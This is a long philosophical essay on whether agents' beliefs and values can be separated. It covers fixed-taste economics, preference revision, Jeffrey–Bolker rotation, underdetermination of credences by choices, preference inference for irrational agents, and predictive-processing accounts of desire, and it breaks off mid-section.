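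In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They say there is no point in arguing about tastes for the same reason there is no point in arguing about the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everybody.

Stigler and Becker argue that someone who comes to love classical music by listening to it has not changed what she values, though she appears to have. On their account, people want "music appreciation" rather than records or concerts, and they produce it from their own time and skill. Suppose an hour of Bach gives her one unit of appreciation as a beginner and three once she is practised. Each unit then takes a third as much time, so she consumes more of it, although she values each unit as much as before.

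They argue that experience has the opposite effect with heroin. Each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so she later needs more of the drug to get the same euphoria. If her demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that it drops only a little as euphoria takes more heroin to produce, she will use more heroin over time and get less euphoria from it. Her tastes stay the same throughout. One testable prediction is that a tax should reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods only a little, and the use of beneficially addictive goods much more.

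Unlike Bradley's classical model, these explanations appeal to skills and costs rather than information. For instance, a walker with a bad knee may get less enjoyment from each mile without having learned anything about the weather. But the strategy in both cases is to look for something deeper that hasn't changed whenever a final value seems to have changed.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and they defend it as a fruitful way to do economics. Economists who assume fixed tastes keep looking for differences in prices and incomes that could explain a change in behaviour, instead of attributing it to taste and investigating no further. This is a good reason for economists to be slow to explain behaviour by changing tastes, but it is little evidence that tastes never change.

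Bradley objects that keeping everyone's tastes fixed requires us to assume hidden changes of belief, which may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. The strategy also requires us to decide in advance what people ultimately want. It implies that a listener who says she has come to love Bach for its own sake really wanted appreciation all along. Heroin also acts on the brain, and if a person's values depend on her brain, it would be surprising if years of heavy use altered her capacity for euphoria but none of her values.

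### One changed taste and its neighbours

If tastes do change, one change can force others. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, imagines someone who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying both menus again, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. If her other preferences stay the same, the three form a cycle.

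She could move the Afghan restaurant to the bottom of her list or the Chinese one to the top, and either move would reverse two of her three pairwise preferences. She could also reverse the whole list, which would change all three. Grüne-Yanoff thinks this would be excessive without a special reason, because revising preferences takes effort, old preferences store the results of past thinking, and people need some stability to make plans. A rival model by Sven Ove Hansson rules out the complete reversal because it selects the smallest consistent revision.

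Bradley's model doesn't rule out that learning a fact changes what an agent values. But anyone applying his formula must first supply new desirabilities for all three restaurants, so they must already have decided whether those values changed. Grüne-Yanoff considers this unrealistic. His favourite lunch place has 23 items on the menu, and when he changes his mind about two of them, he doesn't first reassess all 23. The model also can't represent someone who prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese but has never compared Afghan with Chinese, although such a person may have less to revise.

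He tries to repair the model by adding a measure of how far apart two sets of desirabilities are. One natural measure uses the size of the shifts, but it rates all three revisions as equally large. Another counts how many restaurants get a new desirability. It gives the right answer for three restaurants but questionable answers for four.

The smallest change isn't always the best one. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, someone who has stopped liking the first may have good reason to stop liking the second. Grüne-Yanoff accepts this and admits that Hansson's model doesn't handle it easily either. Bradley, following Jeffrey, regards preference change as a matter of judgement rather than the output of a mechanism, so he might be content to let the diner decide.

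The same problem affects beliefs. Suppose a racegoer thinks Arrow is more likely to win than Bramble, and Bramble more likely than Comet. Then she looks at the horses and becomes convinced that Comet has a better chance than Arrow. She has the same three ways to reorder her list, and Jeffrey's rule doesn't help until she has new probabilities for all three horses. Grüne-Yanoff's criticism therefore identifies a gap in the Bayesian account of both kinds of change. It doesn't show that beliefs change by rule and values don't, so it gives dualists no extra support.

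### Is there a bottom layer?

Saying that an agent's final values stayed fixed assumes that some outcomes can be described in enough detail to settle everything she cares about. Abram Demski (2020) questions this assumption in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, arguing that a rational agent can have expectations about how good various events would be without having a utility for any complete world.

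In the version of Jeffrey's theory that he developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, the walker's 8 for the hike is as basic as the 10 and the 0, though we usually think of it as calculated from them. The theory requires only that the 8 be a weighted average of the other two. We can divide "dry hike" into dry hikes alone and dry hikes with friends, then divide those again, and Bolker's axioms assume that this process never ends.

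Demski's main example is a button that an agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whenever that happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that tried to compute the utility of a complete history would check day 1, then day 2, and so on. If the agent never pressed the button, the program would run forever without returning −10.

Yet the agent can easily keep a sensible estimate of how well things are going without evaluating an infinite history. Suppose it starts with a 1/2 chance of never pressing the button, a 1/4 chance of pressing it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, 1/16 on day 3, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the chance that it will ever press the button is 1/3, and its expected utility is about −3.3. After two days, the chance is 1/5 and the expected utility is −6.

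A reviewer commenting beneath the post questions whether we need to allow for preferences like these at all, since the theory of agents with computable utilities is still far from complete. Even if Demski is right, he has shown only that a rational agent *can* do without a utility function over worlds, and some agents may still have one. For humans, though, Demski finds it easier to believe in expectations about events than in a utility function. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, also doubts that we can find all of a person's values in explicit representations of reward or expected value.

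If there is no bottom layer of complete worlds, the dualist can't say that learning leaves their utilities unchanged. But she can still say that when an agent conditions on E, all the propositions that imply E keep their desirabilities relative to one another. For the walker, "a dry hike after a forecast of rain" beats "the museum after a forecast of rain" by 4 points both before and after the forecast. So the earlier question still distinguishes a change in the odds from a change in taste, at least if we can identify the agent's credences. That is difficult when different pairs of credences and desirabilities fit the same preferences.

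Demski's preferred view is harder for the dualist to accommodate. It draws on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. On this view, the agent keeps estimating how good things are, and may revise its estimates in any way that doesn't make them too easy for a clever bookmaker to exploit. It could change an estimate simply by thinking for longer, and it has no fixed list of utilities to compare the result with.

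### Discovering one's values or changing them

People, too, may be uncertain about what they value. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) point out that we often say things like "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it and didn't care for it". They take this as evidence that people have beliefs about their own values and revise those beliefs much as they revise others.

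A third possible explanation of why the walker's utility for a dry hike fell from 10 to 5 is that she never knew how much dry hikes were worth to her. If she was 50% confident that they were worth 15 and 50% confident that they were worth 5, she would have planned as if they were worth 10. If she then went on one and found that they were worth 5, she would have acted as if her tastes had changed, although she had only learned what they were.

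But facts about the outside world don't seem to tell anyone what to value, so beliefs about one's own values need some other evidence. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this evidence comes from the brain's reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust. In their example, someone eats escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them, and concludes that she values them. Then she hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers her estimate of how much she values them. Next she hears that they are healthy. She already believes that she values health, so she raises her estimate without any new feeling of pleasure. Finally, she realizes that she would feel disgusted by any insect in her mouth, so her disgust is weak evidence about her values, and she partly reverses the earlier drop.

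Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Suppose she was initially 20% confident that eating escamoles went against her values. She thought she would certainly feel disgust if it did, and had a 25% chance of feeling it if it didn't. Out of 100 such cases, she would expect disgust in all 20 where it did and in 20 of the 80 where it didn't, so feeling disgust raises her confidence to 50%. If she then realises that her aversion to insects would have produced the disgust either way, her confidence should return to 20%.

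The first objection to this account is that she may have learned about escamoles and not about herself. If she has always liked buttery, nutty food, then she learned from her first mouthful only that escamoles are buttery and nutty. Some discoveries are like this. But the last step is harder to describe this way, because by then she is deciding which of her reactions to count as her own values and is no longer learning anything about the food.

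It is also unclear what would make a person's judgment about her own values correct. Wentworth and Lorell concede in a follow-up post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, that values are "fictional" in a sense. They think we can learn about our values through our reward signals, much as we can learn about Harry Potter through books and films. But suppose a woman who loves singing finds it pointless whenever she is ill. She could say that illness distorts her reactions, or that she values singing only when she is well. Her reactions fit both descriptions equally well. A defender could answer that evidence never fully determines many useful quantities, and that she might still have good reason to prefer the simpler description. That would make her uncertainty normal, but it wouldn't show that there is a fact about which description is correct.

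Another reply, from a reader of the original post, is that a person's beliefs about her values can change those values. Suppose Leila has played the cello for pleasure since childhood. After a miserable month of practice, she concludes that she never really loved it. She plays less and gets worse, and soon playing is a chore, which seems to confirm her conclusion. If she had blamed the month on tiredness, she might have kept practising, improved, and enjoyed the cello more than ever, which would have seemed to confirm that she loved it.

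We can therefore ask what would have happened if Leila had reached the other conclusion. If her later experience would have corrected it, there was probably something about herself for her to discover. If her experience would have confirmed that conclusion too, she partly made the value what it is by coming to believe in it. A dualist can accept that this happens, since Leila's belief changed how much she practised, which changed what she enjoyed, and a cause can be a different kind of thing from its effect. But the dualist must then give up the idea that a person's final values stay fixed while her beliefs change.

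## Can choices alone separate an agent's beliefs from its values?

An observer could talk to Leila about the cello to learn whether her beliefs or her values had changed. Many economists and decision theorists have instead hoped to infer a person's beliefs and values from her choices alone.

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai asked why human preferences should split into beliefs and values. The question matters because people think beliefs can be right or wrong, but are less sure that values can be. Dai's example was a proposal for an AI that would work out what an ideal humanity would want, partly by replacing people's false beliefs while treating their values with much more respect. Carrying out that plan would require knowing which attitudes were beliefs.

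Dai split the question into two parts. The first is why human preferences look even roughly like those of an expected utility maximiser. The second is why, given that they do, we describe them with one function for probability and another for utility.

The first puzzle concerns a condition called Independence, under which what you prefer to happen in one possible world shouldn't depend on what would happen in another. Suppose one box gives you an apple if a coin lands heads and an orange if it lands tails, and another does the reverse. You would violate Independence if you preferred each box to a guaranteed apple and also to a guaranteed orange. A reader objected that a Nintendo is worth more to someone who also gets a Nintendo game. Dai replied that the console and the game belong to the same possible world, so the example doesn't violate Independence.

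The second puzzle comes from Vladimir Nesov's observation that two probability functions can replace a probability function and a utility function. The walker from earlier faces a 20% chance of rain and, we now assume, is equally likely to hike or to visit the museum. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility gives 0.4 × 10 = 4 for a dry hike, 0 for a wet one and 0.5 × 6 = 3 for the museum. Dividing these by their total, 7, gives weights of 57%, 0% and 43%, which can serve as the second set of probabilities. An option's weight divided by its probability is 1.14 for the hike and 0.86 for the museum. These are in the ratio 8 to 6, the same as the expected utilities.

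When the forecast of rain arrives, we condition both functions on it. The hike's weight falls to 40% and the museum's rises to 60%, while each option still has a probability of 50%. The ratios of weight to probability are now 0.8 and 1.2, or 4 to 6, which is again correct. The forecast changed both functions in this representation, whereas it left the utilities unchanged in the usual one. But this doesn't show that the forecast changed the walker's final values, because the ratio for a dry hike is still 10/6 of the museum's.

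Dai offered two tentative reasons why people might nevertheless use the ordinary split. First, it saves effort, because only one of the two functions needs updating. Second, if people share roughly the same starting beliefs and put most of their differences into their values, they can pass on conclusions without passing on all the evidence. Both would explain why the split is useful to creatures like us, but Dai left open whether every rational mind would have it.

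### Two stallholders

Marta and Tomas each run a market stall and must decide tonight whether to sell ice cream or pancakes tomorrow. Ice cream brings in £60 on a hot day and nothing on a cold one. Pancakes bring in £20 on a hot day and £30 on a cold one. Marta thinks hot and cold weather are equally likely, and each £10 is worth 1 unit of value to her whatever the weather. Tomas thinks a hot day is twice as likely as a cold one, but £10 is worth half as much to him on a hot day as on a cold one, perhaps because he has heating to pay for when it is cold.

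| | Chance of a hot day | Ice cream (hot, cold) | Pancakes (hot, cold) | Expected utility of ice cream | Expected utility of pancakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 1/2 | 6, 0 | 2, 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Tomas | 2/3 | 3, 0 | 1, 3 | 2 | 1.67 |

They both sell ice cream. They would also agree about any other stock, because all of Tomas's expected utilities are two thirds of Marta's. The recipe is general. Pick any positive number k(w) for each world w, and set

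P′(w) = P(w) × k(w) / Z

U′(a, w) = U(a, w) / k(w)

Here U(a, w) is the utility of doing a in world w, and Z is the sum of P(w) × k(w) over all worlds. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add to 1. When we multiply the new probability by the new utility, k(w) cancels, so every option's expected utility is divided by Z. In Tomas's case, k is 2 for hot days and 1 for cold ones, and Z is 1.5.

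Watching how Marta and Tomas respond to evidence doesn't separate their beliefs from their values. Suppose both think that a red sunset comes before 80% of hot days and 20% of cold ones. If they see one, Marta becomes 80% confident of heat and Tomas 89%. The expected utilities of ice cream and pancakes are then 4.8 and 2.2 for her, and 2.67 and 1.22 for him, which is the same ratio. If the sunset isn't red, her confidence falls to 20% and his to 33%, and both switch to pancakes. The same holds for any evidence, because conditioning keeps the relative odds of the worlds that remain, so his products of probability and utility in those worlds stay proportional to hers.

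The match requires Tomas to have state-dependent utilities, meaning that the same £10 is worth more to him in some states of the world than in others. Decision theorists often rule this out. A representation theorem, such as the one the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, shows that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, exactly one probability function represents her as an expected utility maximiser, provided that each prize has the same utility in every state. Tomas prefers more money to less in any weather and makes the same choices as Marta, so such a theorem would assign him the same 50% probability as her. Meacham and Weisberg point out in *Rejecting Representationalism* that a representation with state-independent utilities is unlikely to be correct for people like us.

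Marta and Tomas do differ in one preference. Marta would rather have a hot day with ice cream to sell, worth 6, than a cold day with pancakes, worth 3. Tomas finds these equally good. But neither of them can choose the weather, so this difference never affects what they choose to sell.

### Rotating beliefs into values

In the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, even a complete list of an agent's preferences, including which of any two pieces of news it would rather hear, doesn't uniquely determine its beliefs and values.

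To see why, we can plot each proposition as an arrow from the origin of a graph. The arrow's horizontal length is the proposition's probability, and its height is the probability multiplied by the desirability. Its slope is then the desirability, so the agent prefers the proposition whose arrow has the greater slope. If two propositions can't both be true, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows.

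If we rotate the whole graph, every slope changes, but the steeper of any two arrows stays steeper as long as every arrow still points to the right. So all the preferences stay the same, although the probabilities and desirabilities we read off the graph change. This is called Jeffrey–Bolker rotation.

A traveller at a fork doesn't know which of two worlds she is in. In the L-world, the left path leads to a rich and generous city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the R-world, the right path leads to a pleasant village (+0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). She thinks the worlds are equally likely and hasn't decided which way to go, so she gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of 25%. The left path has a desirability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, and the right path has a desirability of −0.25.

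Turning the graph 30° anticlockwise, and rescaling so that the probabilities again add to 1, gives these figures:

| | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, L-world | 25% | 1 | 11% | 3.73 |
| Right path, L-world | 25% | −1 | 39% | −0.27 |
| Left path, R-world | 25% | −0.5 | 32% | 0.06 |
| Right path, R-world | 25% | 0.5 | 18% | 1.51 |

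The left path now has a desirability of about 0.97 and the right path about 0.29, so she still goes left. Each world still has a probability of 50%, but she now has the strange belief that going left is evidence that she is in the R-world (75%) and going right is evidence that she is in the L-world (69%). The stakes in the L-world have also doubled, from a gap of 2 between the paths to a gap of 4. This makes up for going left being evidence that she is in the R-world, where the left path is bad.

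That correlation is a reason to doubt that the rotated figures could describe an ordinary traveller. Someone who is sure that the landscape doesn't depend on her choice will normally treat the two as independent, but the rotated probabilities make them correlated. The symmetry also depends on treating an act as evidence about the world. Jeffrey's desirability does this, but causal decision theory doesn't, so it doesn't preserve the symmetry. Suppose the traveller thinks she is equally likely to take a sure 0.2 or a gamble that pays +1 in one world and −1 in another, and that the two worlds are equally likely whichever she chooses. On the original figures, she should take the sure 0.2. After a 30° rotation, a causal decision theorist would take the gamble, valuing it at about 1.12 and the sure option at 0.88.

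Rotation fails altogether if it gives some proposition a probability of zero or less. If a tautology has desirability 0, as it does for the traveller, turning the graph anticlockwise by an angle θ changes the probability of A to

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 − V(A) × tan θ)

Good news therefore becomes less probable and bad news more probable, while neutral propositions, like being in the L-world, keep their old probabilities. The tangent of 30° is about 0.58, so a 30° rotation is impossible if anything is worth 1.73 or more. The traveller's values run from −1 to 1, so we could turn her graph by anything less than 45° in either direction. If an agent's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, even the smallest turn gives something a negative probability, so her preferences determine her probabilities uniquely. Broome (1990) sets out this result of Bolker's in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected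 Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, but adds that it isn't clear what would be special about such an agent's preferences.

### What would make the split unique?

Broome explains that rival theories determine probabilities more tightly because they start from more preferences. They require the agent to rank gambles that attach any outcome to any event, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. With gambles at agreed odds, we could tell the two travellers apart. On the original figures, the village is exactly as good as a 75% chance of the city and a 25% chance of the bandits. On the rotated figures, the village is worth 1.51 and the gamble 2.73. But a coin can't determine the weather or move a city, so the agent would have to imagine causal powers that nothing has. Jeffrey thought his theory's main advantage was that it doesn't require this.

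A more practical method is to offer bets. If Marta is indifferent between winning £10 on a hot day and winning £10 on a cold one, she seems to think heat and cold equally likely. But Tomas is indifferent too, even though he thinks the chance of heat is 2/3, because he values £10 half as much on a hot day (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1). An observer who infers that both are 50% confident of heat is right about Marta but wrong about Tomas. To find out what Tomas believes, the observer needs a prize that he values equally in all weathers. A ticket for a concert next month might do, and if so, Tomas would rather win it on a hot day. But someone defending a rival interpretation could always say that the ticket's value to him also varies with the weather, and no choice Tomas made would refute this.

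The observer could ask them how likely a hot day is. If they are sincere, Marta will say 50% and Tomas 67%. Paying them to be accurate could hide this difference. Economists have payment schemes under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting her true credence. But money earned on a hot day is worth half as much to Tomas as money earned on other days, so he would do best under such a scheme by reporting 50%. Unpaid reports are useful because people often say what they think even when nothing depends on their answer. But an observer who relies on this is already assuming something about what they believe and want.

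Some kinds of choice reveal more. The recipe that produced Tomas works because it divides the expected utility of every option by the same number. If an option changes the odds of the states themselves, as a better lock makes a burglary less likely, that number can differ between options and the choices may no longer match. (A sceptic could restore the match by redefining the states as whatever was settled before the agent acted.) Similarly, someone who considers several probability assignments and judges each option by the least favourable would need a different divisor for each assignment. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* shows that in general models of such agents, who depart from expected utility because they are unsure of the odds, choices often determine both beliefs and state-dependent utilities. Their beliefs may therefore be easier to infer than those of agents who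 maximise expected utility.

David Lewis thought that an agent's choices radically underdetermine its beliefs and values, and Elliott (2021) agrees in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*. Suppose we knew everything a man will ever perceive and how he would behave after any course of experience. Three possible worlds could be alike in everything he perceives and does, and differ only in, say, what happens in a distant galaxy. One interpretation gives him credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in these worlds and values of 3, 6 and 9. Another gives him credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. On both, the three worlds have a total credence of 0.6 and an average value, weighted by credence, of 7, so the two interpretations predict the same behaviour whatever he learns.

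Elliott thinks that asking what someone would choose from every possible pair of options would not get us further in separating her beliefs from her values, because changing her options usually changes her beliefs too. Suppose a woman deciding where to have dinner has a hundred options, including singing a power ballad and dancing like a chicken. If she found that only the 83rd and 84th best were left, she would have learned something startling about how the world works. We could then learn little from her choice about how she ranks those two options now.

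Knowing the mechanism would help more. If we knew which state of a person's brain held her credences and which held her values, we could ask how each would behave in other combinations. With Marta's odds and his own utilities, Tomas would put ice cream at 1.5 and pancakes at 2, and would sell pancakes. In the galaxy example, combining the first set of credences with the second set of values gives an average of 6 instead of 7. But Elliott argues that recombination can't distinguish the original interpretation from a third one that reverses both of the original lists, with credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 9, 6 and 3.

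Lewis's own solution was to require that we credit a person with attitudes reasonable for someone who has lived his life. If Tomas has seen the same weather records as Marta, and half of the days in them were hot, that is a reason to assign him her 50% too. The principle is sensible, and people seem to apply it to one another all the time, but the interpreter adds it to the evidence from choices.

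Elliott also points out that the argument from Lewis assumes a person's basic values never change. Suppose instead that a man will come to care more and more about his partner's welfare if, and only if, he believes the relationship is loving. Two interpretations that predict the same choices today but differ on whether he has this belief would then predict different choices in later years. So if beliefs changed basic values in a regular way, choices over time could separate beliefs from values better than they can for an agent with fixed values. Elliott doubts that real changes are regular enough to remove most of the underdetermination.

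### If the agent may be irrational

All these interpretations assume that the agent chooses well given her own beliefs and values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider machines that try to learn what people want by observing them. Such a machine has to split a person's behaviour into a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. This raises the same problem as separating beliefs from values, although the division is not quite the same, because the planner includes all of the person's rationality and bias, and false beliefs are only one of the things that can cause it to make mistakes.

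Whatever a person does, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour from any reward function, so without some limit on planners, any reward function fits any behaviour. A machine that knew nothing else about the person's reward function therefore couldn't protect itself against serious error. Whatever it did, it would fall short of the best achievable reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

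A natural reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the planner and the reward function, and find that this doesn't help. Consider the walker who hikes in good weather and goes to the museum when the forecast is bad. The following explanations all fit:

- The walker likes dry hikes and plans sensibly, with a few human failings.
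- The walker wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule for what to do in each situation.
- The walker wants only to do, at each moment, exactly what the walker does at that moment.
- The walker loves getting soaked and hates dry hikes, but always plans in exactly the wrong way.

The second and third explanations are among the simplest, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. The fourth is almost as simple as the first, since it only puts a minus sign in front of both the wants and the planning. So preferring simpler explanations doesn't even show whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

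Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are close to the simplest possible in any reasonable programming language. They also conjecture that a sensible explanation must be more complicated, because it would need so much detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. The conjecture seems plausible, but the argument doesn't depend on it very much, because simplicity would give us no reason to prefer the sensible explanation even if it were as short as the others.

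Yet people constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that mistakes become rarer as the evidence improves. A program that answers "no" to a blurred photograph of a cat might be a cat detector making a mistake or a dog detector working correctly. If it answers "yes" to a sharper photograph of the same animal, it is probably a cat detector. This test works well if errors are fairly rare and random, but systematic errors of the kind that interest Armstrong and Mindermann could persist however sharp the photograph.

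### One kind of state, or weak evidence?

Some people take rotation to show that probability and utility are inseparable, and that neither means anything without the other. A comparison with maps gives this view some support. We can rotate a map's axes because north and east are both directions, but rotating a graph of people's heights and incomes doesn't give us new heights and incomes. If credences and desirabilities can be mixed like directions, perhaps they are the same kind of thing too.

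But the mixing preserves only preferences. It would show that beliefs and values were one kind of state only if having them were just a matter of having certain preferences. Meacham and Weisberg argue that it takes more than that. A bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. Likewise, suppose that Sherlock Holmes chooses as an expected utility maximiser would. If he acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires but kept his old preferences, a representation theorem would wrongly assign him his old beliefs and desires. *Realism and representations in decision theory* defends a similar view, that theories which determine the same preferences can still differ as accounts of someone's psychology.

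Meacham and Weisberg add that beliefs are connected with much besides choice, including perception, memory, anger and fear. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. It would be arbitrary to decide what they believe about cockroaches from their preferences alone. Similarly, Marta and Tomas have stocked their stalls with the same things, but he is more confident than she is that tomorrow will be hot, so a cold morning should surprise him more.

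A philosopher could define a person's credences and utilities as whatever numbers best fit her choices. There would then be no fact about whether Tomas's beliefs differ from Marta's. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this changes the subject. On that definition, anyone who has credences and utilities automatically maximises expected utility, so it makes no sense to advise her to do so. If Jones wants nothing more than to drink a glass of old whisky but pours it down the sink, he does what a puritan who wanted to be rid of it would do. We would still say that he acted against his own desire. This reply is convincing as long as we have evidence besides his choices of what Jones wants. It is weaker for a very simple creature that has no feelings, makes no reports and has nothing inside it that resembles a stored belief.

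Probability also has a use that doesn't depend on preferences. The physicist E. T. Jaynes based its rules on consistency conditions for beliefs alone. And people who work with tilted probabilities can usually tell them from their forecasts. A contract that pays £100 if the stock market crashes might sell for £10, even if traders put the chance of a crash at 5%, because money is worth more to people in a crash. Traders use the 10% implied by the price, called a risk-neutral probability, to price other contracts, but they still use the 5% when they want to know how often crashes happen.

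Choices are weak evidence about where beliefs end and values begin. This underdetermination gives little support to a one-kind view, because representing an agent's preferences still takes two functions after a rotation. The duality does count against a dualist who thinks that choices alone reveal the boundary. It is also one of several arguments for the broader thesis that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with reasoning and values that stay fixed. A dualist who wants to answer that thesis or settle the parts question will need evidence about what goes on inside the agent, such as experiments on how brains learn facts and rewards.

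## Does the brain represent goals as predictions?

Predictive processing, an influential theory of the mind, doesn't treat desires as a separate kind of state. It holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals that will arrive from the senses, and that all its activity serves to reduce the gap between the predictions and the signals. On this view, when a hungry person walks to the fridge, her brain predicts that she will soon have eaten, and walking there helps make the prediction true. The theory doesn't explain her action as the result of a belief about the fridge combined with a desire for food.

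### How a prediction can work as a goal

The theory starts with perception. Suppose someone sees a dark shape in the garden at dusk and takes it for a cat. Her brain's model of the world predicts the sensory signals a cat would produce. If the shape spreads its wings, the actual signals differ from the predicted ones, a difference called a prediction error. Her brain can reduce the error by revising the model, so that she sees a crow.

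The other way to reduce a prediction error is to change the signals by acting. Theorists call this active inference, though many now use the name for the whole theory. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations that would come from the muscles and joints of a raised arm, and this prediction acts as the command to move. Because the arm is still hanging down, there is an error, and reflexes contract the muscles until the sensations match the prediction.

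Whether the brain revises its model or acts depends on precision, the weight it gives to the prediction and to the incoming signal. Suppose a walker's brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C, but her senses indicate 35°C. If the two have equal weight, the brain's new estimate is 36°C. If the prediction has 99 times as much weight, the new estimate is 0.99 × 37 + 0.01 × 35 = 36.98°C. A prediction held this firmly works as a goal, because most of the error will remain until she warms up, perhaps by shivering or putting on a coat.

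The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave the theory its mathematics. On his account, the brain minimises a quantity called variational free energy, which Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, write as

F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

Here p(s) is the agent's old credence in each state s of the world, q(s) is the new credence, and o is what the agent observes. The first term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new credences have moved from the old ones. It is the sum of q(s) ln(q(s) / p(s)) over all states, and it is zero when the old and new credences are the same and positive when they differ. The second term measures how well the new credences account for the observation. The agent can change q by revising its model or change o by acting.

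The philosopher Andy Clark concludes from this in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". On his view, someone who wants coffee predicts tasting it, and this prediction both describes what will happen and helps to bring it about. Clark and Gregory both hold one-kind views, but for Gregory a desire for coffee is a belief that one has reason to drink some, while for Clark it is a prediction about what one will taste.

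### Can one state do both jobs?

The walker's brain now puts her temperature at 36.98°C when it is 35°C. This seems wrong, because people who are cold usually know it. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) make this kind of objection in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*. They point out that precision is zero-sum, so giving a prediction more weight means giving less to the evidence against it. So a prediction firm enough to work as a desire can't also be a belief that responds to evidence.

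Their example is a hand reaching for a mug. A single state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I want it on the mug. Defenders of the theory say that the brain turns down the signals from the hand until the movement is complete. But people can see an unexpected disturbance to a reaching movement and correct for it on the way. To do this, they must track where the hand is as well as where it is going.

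Yon and colleagues also cite addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some people feel compelled to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy, and others feel a strong urge to perform a ritual they believe has no effect. These cases seem weaker than the example of the reaching hand. Clark could say that the addict firmly predicts taking the drug and separately predicts that it won't be pleasant. The two predictions are about different things, so they can differ without either being a desire in the traditional sense.

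Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, and object only to the claim that no level does. A reflex that corrects the position of an arm could work with one state instead of a separate belief and desire, much like the hen's food call that Millikan described. Krupnik (2025) describes a still simpler system in *Born to act*. In bacteria, chemical sensors directly drive the motor, so a bacterium can't sense a change and delay its response. A honeybee can watch another bee's dance to the end before it flies to the flowers. Once an animal can wait and choose, it needs some way to compare what would happen with what it wants.

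### The dark room

The best-known objection to the theory is that, if it were true, people would all shut themselves in dark rooms. Someone in a dark, silent room can predict her sensory signals almost perfectly, so if her brain only reduced prediction errors, she should go in and stay there.

The usual reply is that she also predicts a full stomach, normal blood sugar and something new to look at. As she gets hungry, her brain's prediction of a full stomach becomes more and more wrong, and she can make it accurate only by leaving the room to eat. Theorists call such predictions optimistic priors. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to something before getting new evidence, and these priors are optimistic because they describe a life that is going well.

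The reply explains why she leaves, but it requires her brain to keep predicting a full stomach however long she goes without food. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum discuss a dilemma that the philosopher Colin Klein bases on this requirement. If experience can't revise the predictions that drive action, people can't learn that something is no longer worth doing. If experience can revise them, someone who goes thirsty for a few days might learn to predict that she doesn't drink when she is thirsty, and so stop looking for water.

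Suppose someone's brain predicts "when I'm thirsty, I drink tap water", and then she hears that the tap water is contaminated. The prediction has to change when she hears this news, but not when she goes on a long walk without water. It could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would need further exceptions for every other reason not to drink, and no one could be born with them all. Klein thinks a Humean can explain the case more easily by saying that her desires change, so that she now prefers bottled water, while her other beliefs stay the same.

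Only an instrumental value has changed here, but the dilemma remains. Her brain would still need to hold fixed the prediction that she will be healthy and not thirsty, while readily revising predictions about what comes out of the tap. Something has to determine which predictions the brain holds fixed and which it revises.

People sometimes cling to predictions because they like them. Hyland and Albarracin model this as a trade-off between how useful a new belief would be to hold and how far it diverges from the old one. For example, a politician may resist evidence against her party's policy because she would lose friends if she accepted it. In simulations, the model reproduced confirmation bias and the way two groups' attitudes can move further apart. But the model needs a measure of usefulness in addition to the agent's picture of the world. It shows how an agent's values might distort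 her beliefs, but it doesn't support the idea that values are themselves beliefs.

### Scoring plans by expected free energy

Since 2015, Friston and others have given the theory a way to compare plans. The agent works out what would probably happen under each plan and compares this with what it would prefer to happen. It expresses its preferences as a probability distribution, with high probabilities for the outcomes it most wants. A plan's score is its expected free energy, and lower scores are better:

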